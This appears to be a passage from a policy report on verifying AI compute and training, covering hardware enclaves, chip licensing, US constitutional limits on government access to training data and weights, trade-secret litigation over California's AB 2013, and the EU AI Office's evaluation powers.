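Attestation and enclaves depend on hardware that may be in the developer's own building. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves. Chip makers designed current enclaves mainly to protect customers who share a cloud computer, not to withstand a government with a laboratory and physical possession of the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* replies that protection needn't be perfect. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly try to change software, and existing protections can make that difficult. A state could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive and, as Shavit also expected, would leave traces. The paper therefore compares the right standard to that of nuclear inspection, which aims to make cheating detectable. It considers a flaw deliberately introduced during design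 or manufacturing a more serious threat, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

This reply works better for a test than for constant monitoring. The biology test needs a few machines for a few days. The two sides could buy the machines at random, keep them at a neutral site and examine them afterwards. Monitoring every training run would mean relying on hundreds of thousands of chips for years, in buildings that the inspected party controls.

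Besides using the security features in chips, governments could attach separate monitoring devices and encourage employees to report violations. If three checks each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, a violation would escape all of them about 6 per cent of the time. In practice the failures would be related, since a state hiding a project would also put pressure on its staff. Many of the monitoring devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested a complete system against a determined opponent.

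### Surveillance and remote control

A processor that can inspect all of a chip's work for one purpose could be used for others. A later government might change the firmware to report which customers train models in a certain language, or what they use those models for. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

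Offline licensing goes beyond reporting by requiring a chip to get regular permission from an authority to keep working at full speed. Petrie has designed a version with about 10,000 small security circuits spread across the chip, which would take up roughly half a per cent of the transistors in an H100. Each circuit would stop part of the chip if its licence ran out. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down another country's data centres, a power the International Atomic Energy Agency does not have over nuclear plants. Countries that import American chips therefore have good reason to refuse.

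Supporters suggest publishing the designs so that outsiders can check what the hardware reports, and requiring several governments to approve each licence. These measures would make abuse harder, but the governments involved could still agree to misuse their ability to monitor and disable chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that better engineering alone can't remove the conflict. A government can at least avoid giving itself more power over chips than it needs. Hardware that reports an agreed total and has no off-switch is less dangerous than hardware that requires a licence, and an enclave test on a few machines needs neither kind of hardware.

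### A private answer from a weak test

An enclave can guarantee that the government's test ran correctly, but not that the test was good. If the model refused half of the questions, the enclave would report a low score, and the government would have the same trouble interpreting it as Shavit's inspectors would have with only a pass or fail result.

The developer could, however, reveal more than a pass or fail with little risk to the weights. If each of the 500 questions has four options, a full list of the model's choices contains at most 1,000 bits of information. The weights in the example contain 1.6 trillion bits, so even a malicious marking program could leak almost none of them through such a list. The program could also count refusals, repeat each question several times and fine-tune the model before asking again, all inside the enclave. Written answers are more sensitive, but the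 two sides could agree to let a few cleared evaluators read a sample.

### Which questions still need the data

When a rule concerns what a model can do, these tools remove most of the reason for officials to see training data. The government in the example can get its answer without seeing the data or the weights, and the 2026 pilot suggests that this is already practical for some commercial models.

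They can also check narrow claims about the data. A program in an enclave could search the training set for the 500 test questions, or for a list of virus sequences, and report only how many it found. Such a program can confirm that the data contain none of 5,000 listed sequences, but it can't confirm that the data contain nothing dangerous. To find hazards that nobody has listed, an expert has to look at some of the data, though that expert could work for an independent auditor.

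A developer could also submit a clean dataset that it never used. To show that a training run used the submitted dataset, the developer would need the training records discussed in the previous section, or proofs of training, which don't yet work at this scale. A model the developer never declares won't reach the enclave, so governments would still need usage records and inspections to find it.

These tools can't show a developer's purpose either. Models trained by a vaccine company and by a group planning an attack could get the same high score on the biology test, so enforcing a law against training for a harmful purpose would probably still require investigators to read some of the data.

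## What governments may lawfully demand to see

A government can test a model or search a dataset only if someone hands it over. In the United States, the Constitution limits what officials can demand, and the limits depend heavily on whether they ask the compute provider or the developer. Lu's article, which is mainly about providers, appeared in autumn 2025, before a Supreme Court ruling that supports part of her argument and before European officials gained the power to require developers to provide access to their models.

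The US Department of Commerce's draft rule would have made cloud providers report training runs for models with certain dangerous capabilities. A provider would have to look at the customer's model or data to judge those capabilities, and it can't if the customer encrypts them and holds the only keys. Microsoft says it builds no backdoors into its products and doesn't give any government the ability to break its encryption. Amazon's staff can maintain its confidential machines only through a limited set of commands that don't give access to customers' data.

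Such a provider might therefore have to build a way to bypass its own encryption. Lu expects customers to object under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and providers to object under the First, which protects free speech.

### Billing records and encrypted data

Officials carry out a "search" in the constitutional sense when they intrude on something that a person keeps private and that society accepts as private. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that recording the telephone numbers a person dials, unlike listening to the call, is not a search, because the caller has voluntarily given the numbers to the telephone company. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine, and several appeals courts have since applied it to internet addresses.

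Lu reasons that chip-hours, usage logs and payment details are like dialled numbers, so the government could probably get them without a warrant. The rulings on telephone numbers and internet addresses are established law. It is fairly safe to predict that courts would extend them to compute records, since a provider has to count chip-hours to send a bill.

A customer's code, data and model are more like the conversation itself, and Lu expects the Fourth Amendment to protect them if the customer has encrypted them. There is less precedent for this. A federal court in Texas compared encrypted files to objects in an opaque container, and one in New York accepted that a password and encryption supported a laptop user's claim to privacy. When Lu wrote, the Supreme Court had not decided whether encrypting data makes it legally private.

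The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting data does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment. He compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the police from translating a letter. His critics reply that a clever reader can learn a language or guess a code word, but can't guess an encryption key. Kerr's argument works best when officials already have the encrypted data lawfully and only want to read it. It helps a government less when officials must first make a provider hand over the data.

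The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) made Lu's prediction about stored data more likely to come true. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained Google's location records for phones near the bank. The Court held that this was a search, even though the suspect had turned on Google's location service and the police got only about two hours of his movements. The majority compared the records to emails and documents, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. The Court didn't have to decide how the law treats emails and documents, but lower courts will probably take the comparison seriously.

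The ruling may not extend to companies that rent chips, because it relies heavily on how much a phone reveals about its owner's private life and how hard it is to live without one. A company that rents 20,000 chips has made a business decision and could have bought its own. Three of the nine justices dissented, and two of them, Alito and Barrett, would have applied the third-party doctrine, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Some state courts have also applied the doctrine broadly to digital records. The lawyer Fallon cites a 2025 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

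*Chatrie* also slightly weakens the case for free access to usage records. Phone companies keep location records for their own business too, and the Court had already protected those in 2018, so being a business record is no longer enough to make something freely available to the government. Regulators can probably still collect chip-hours, because they reveal very little about anyone's private life. Detailed chip readings are less certain, because a court might treat them as content if officials could reconstruct users' text from them, as researchers have done with some mixture-of-experts models.

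A government couldn't avoid the problem by taking only a small sample of the training data. The Court rejected the argument that two hours of location records were too few to count, and the same reasoning would probably apply to 1,000 documents from a dataset of billions.

Even if the Fourth Amendment protects training data, officials can search it with a warrant. To get one, they normally have to show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Usage records are little help here, since in the earlier example of 40 large runs, 4 of them dangerous, the records looked the same for all 40. A judge would want a reason to suspect one developer rather than the other 39, and much of the evidence for that is in the data the officials want to search. Officials would also have to name a crime, and training a large model is not one in itself.

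The draft rule's AI reports covered only foreign customers, who may have weaker rights. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Data on a server in Virginia is inside the United States, but government lawyers would surely still cite the ruling against a foreign developer with no other connection to the country. Lu's privacy argument is therefore strongest for American developers, whom the reports didn't cover.

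### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and private companies only when they act as its agents. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent when it compared hashes of users' files with hashes of known images of child sexual abuse. Federal law required Google to report such images if it found them, but didn't require it to look for them.

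Lu thinks the draft rule would have passed the same test because it required providers to report what they knew without ordering them to search. She is more concerned about a stricter rule, which nobody has adopted, that would make providers inspect customers' training data. Courts might well treat those providers as government agents, and their inspections would then have to meet the standards for a police search.

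Many possible rules lie between those two, and the result could depend on the company's motives. Appeals courts use different tests, several of which consider whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own interests. In one case, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for its monitoring was enough. Cloud companies could point to their own bans on harmful use, but an independent purpose would be hard to believe if the monitoring began when a new law took effect.

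A second problem arises when software flags a customer and officials then open the files. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have ruled that officials go beyond the company's own search if they open a file that no employee has viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officials to open such files without a warrant, in *Miller*'s case because Google's matching was so reliable that opening the file revealed almost nothing new. A provider's workload classifier would be a much weaker basis, because it can recognise that a customer is training a model, but an official who opened the training data would learn much more than that. Even the more permissive courts might therefore require a warrant.

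The government could argue that customers consent to searches when they accept a provider's terms of service. A federal court in California accepted this argument in 2020, in a case about files on Microsoft's OneDrive. But in 2010 the Sixth Circuit had held that users could still expect privacy in their emails even though the internet company's terms gave it access. Kerr is sceptical of the privacy argument from encryption, but he thinks terms of service shouldn't count as consent. Lu doubts that the big three providers' terms amount to consent, because they leave customers in control of their data and don't mention monitoring it for the police.

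Providers could write clearer terms. Judges often worry that ordinary users never read these terms, but a company renting 20,000 chips has lawyers who do. But if a law forced every provider to include the same clause, a customer could reasonably argue that it had no real choice but to accept it.

### Reports, opinions and backdoors

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it, but courts more readily uphold laws that require routine business disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

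Lu expects a law that makes providers report a customer's name, the number of chips and the length of a run to survive a court challenge easily. A law that makes them report whether a model could help an attacker is harder to defend, because the provider would have to decide what counts as malicious and guess what an encrypted model can do. A court might therefore treat the report as an opinion and review the law more strictly.

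That prediction seems less secure than the one about billing records. Banks already have to report transactions they suspect are criminal, so requiring judgement doesn't necessarily make a reporting duty unlawful. A confidential report to a regulator also interferes less with what a company says publicly than a warning printed on its product does. The better objection is practical, because compute providers often can't see their customers' models, whereas banks can see their customers' transactions.

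Lu's argument about backdoors is the most speculative. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its commitment to privacy, so forcing the company to weaken it would make the company contradict itself. She thinks courts would apply their strictest test and reject a general backdoor, because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models. A malicious customer could also get around the backdoor by adding another layer of encryption.

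Other scholars reply that encryption software running on a server is purely functional, like a lock, so the First Amendment doesn't protect it. Since 1994, Congress has also required telephone companies to build networks that police can lawfully wiretap, although the law generally doesn't make the companies decrypt messages when they lack the key. The dispute between Apple and the FBI could have clarified the matter but ended without a ruling. A law requiring backdoors would be a bad way to find dangerous models, but nobody can yet be sure it would be unconstitutional.

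### Putting the duty on the developer

Most of these difficulties disappear if the government asks the developer instead. The developer has the keys to its own data, so nobody has to break encryption. It also isn't searching anyone else's files on the government's behalf.

American agencies can demand a company's records without suspecting it of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed such demands if the agency has the authority to make them, the demand isn't too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A regulator could probably demand training logs and test results this way if Congress or a state gave it the authority.

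The company must have a chance to object. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because owners who refused could be arrested without first having a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. An AI law could avoid this fault by letting developers challenge a demand before any penalty applies.

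Inspectors have more freedom in a few "closely regulated" industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed police to inspect a car junkyard without a warrant because the state had a substantial interest, unannounced inspections were necessary, and the law limited their timing and scope. But in *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. AI development has a much shorter history of regulation. Supporters of inspection could reply that some AI models, like firearms and unlike hotels, pose an obvious danger to the public, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on that argument until a court accepts it.

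When a developer owns its data centre, no outside company holds its billing records, so the regulator has to get them from the developer and can't rely on the third-party doctrine. Inspectors also have to enter private property to examine the chips. If the owner refuses, they will usually need a warrant, but they may not need evidence of wrongdoing. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), about workplace safety inspections, allows a judge to issue a warrant if the agency chose the site under a neutral general plan. Shavit's proposal to pick chips at random seems to fit that rule well, though he was not writing about American warrants.

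According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can examine confidential material without giving the government a copy. How useful an audit is for judging danger will depend on whether the auditor can test models or only check that the developer followed its own procedures.

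### Trade secrets

Developers can also object that their data and methods are trade secrets. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about research that a pesticide company had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them.

The result depended on what the law said when a company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could have a claim if the agency disclosed data from those years. After 1978, the law said the agency might disclose the data, so a company that submitted it anyway had no such claim. An AI law that stated in advance what officials would see, and guaranteed its confidentiality, would therefore be easier to defend in court than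 a sudden demand for the secrets of models already on sale.

A current lawsuit tests some of the limits on what governments may demand. Since January 2026, California's law AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech.

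In March 2026, the court denied xAI's request to block the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* adds that xAI's free speech argument came closer to succeeding. The court treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which is easier for the government to meet than the strict test xAI wanted.

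This was an early ruling, and a company that can identify a specific secret could still succeed. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes xAI's objection harder to believe. But it notes that the law covers systems released before it passed, whose developers had no warning. xAI's case has since moved to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed there in July in favour of transparency. The CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) predicted a decision before the end of the year.

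AB 2013 requires summaries that competitors can read. If a regulator reads the same information in confidence, the information stays mostly secret, so even if xAI wins its challenge to the law, the ruling might not prevent confidential inspections. The information could still leak, and a leak of model weights would cause the greatest loss.

### What European officials can open

The EU places the duty on the developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider" of a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that become gradually stronger, starting with requests for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91*, from its online guide to the Act, sets out the power to demand the records developers must keep and any other information needed to check compliance.

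If the documents aren't enough, officials can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, wants to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

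The Act mentions only technical access "including source code". But *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets officials ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. They can have as much access as the developer's own employees, which would let them do nearly everything the evaluators in the earlier sections wanted to do.

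The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer turn off any logging that would record what officials do with the model. This keeps test questions secret but weakens security, because logs also help a company notice when somebody copies its weights. The Commission can ask for logging to be turned off only as far as the evaluation requires.

Other safeguards protect the developer. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and outside experts must keep what they see confidential. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the past year.

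Training data is missing from the regulation's list of examples. The Commission might get it as extra information under Article 91, or argue that employee-level access includes it. A developer could reply that officials can test the model without the data, and it is uncertain which argument would win.

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far used them cautiously. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. There is no clear public record of the office using Article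 92 to make a company give it access to a model. The Commission has said that it still prefers technical discussions with companies but may use formal powers when those aren't sufficient.

Staffing may be another constraint. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* describes a safety staff that seems small for an office that may have to test models from several leading developers at once.

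Closer access may be coming. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access. The topics include whether evaluators should see training data and when a company can remove material from their reports. Hungary has proposed placing teams of EU safety officials inside the companies, where METR's staff have worked by invitation.

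Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access is necessary but not enough. Companies still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This seems a useful addition to Article 91, because an official reading a test score needs to know why the developer considered it good enough.

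### Where useful evidence is harder to demand

The table shows how the law applies to each kind of information. The American entries are mostly predictions, because courts have decided few cases about AI developers.

| Information | From an American compute provider | From an American developer | Under the EU AI Act | Value for judging danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, bills and customer's name | Probably available without a warrant | A reporting law should be enough | Article 91, if needed to check compliance | Low; shows size |
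| Opinion on what a model can do | Open to challenge, and often a guess | Easier to defend if based on the developer's own tests | Article 91 | Depends on the tests |
| Summary of training data | Provider rarely has it | Allowed so far in California; on appeal | Article 91 | Some |
| Training data | Probably needs a warrant; may be unreadable | Possible with a chance to object; trade-secret claims likely | Unclear | Good for intent, weaker for ability |
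| Answers to test questions | Provider usually can't supply them | Possible with a chance to object; little case law | Article 92 | High |
| Weights | Probably needs a warrant; may be unreadable | As for training data, with a greater risk from leaks | Article 92 | High |

The information that officials can most easily get from a compute provider is the least useful. Lu recommends limiting demands to objective usage records, and accepts that this will make compute monitoring less useful to regulators. Her recommendation makes sense for providers, but would be too restrictive if applied to everyone.

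The legal risk for developers depends more on how much secret information a demand exposes than on how useful that information is. An American legislature that wants to learn what models can do therefore has good reason to start by letting evaluators query them on the developer's own machines, while keeping the process confidential and giving the developer a chance to object.

Usage records could still help find developers that don't come forward. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the regulator of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A provider's records show that one customer has used three times that amount, and the regulator has received no notice. The regulator can't tell from the records what the customer's model can do, but they are some evidence that the customer has broken the notification law. The customer may have an innocent explanation, such as many smaller experiments.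 If it refuses to give one, the regulator has a specific reason to demand more information or ask a judge for a warrant. This method can't find developers that train on their own chips, because no outside provider has records of their usage.
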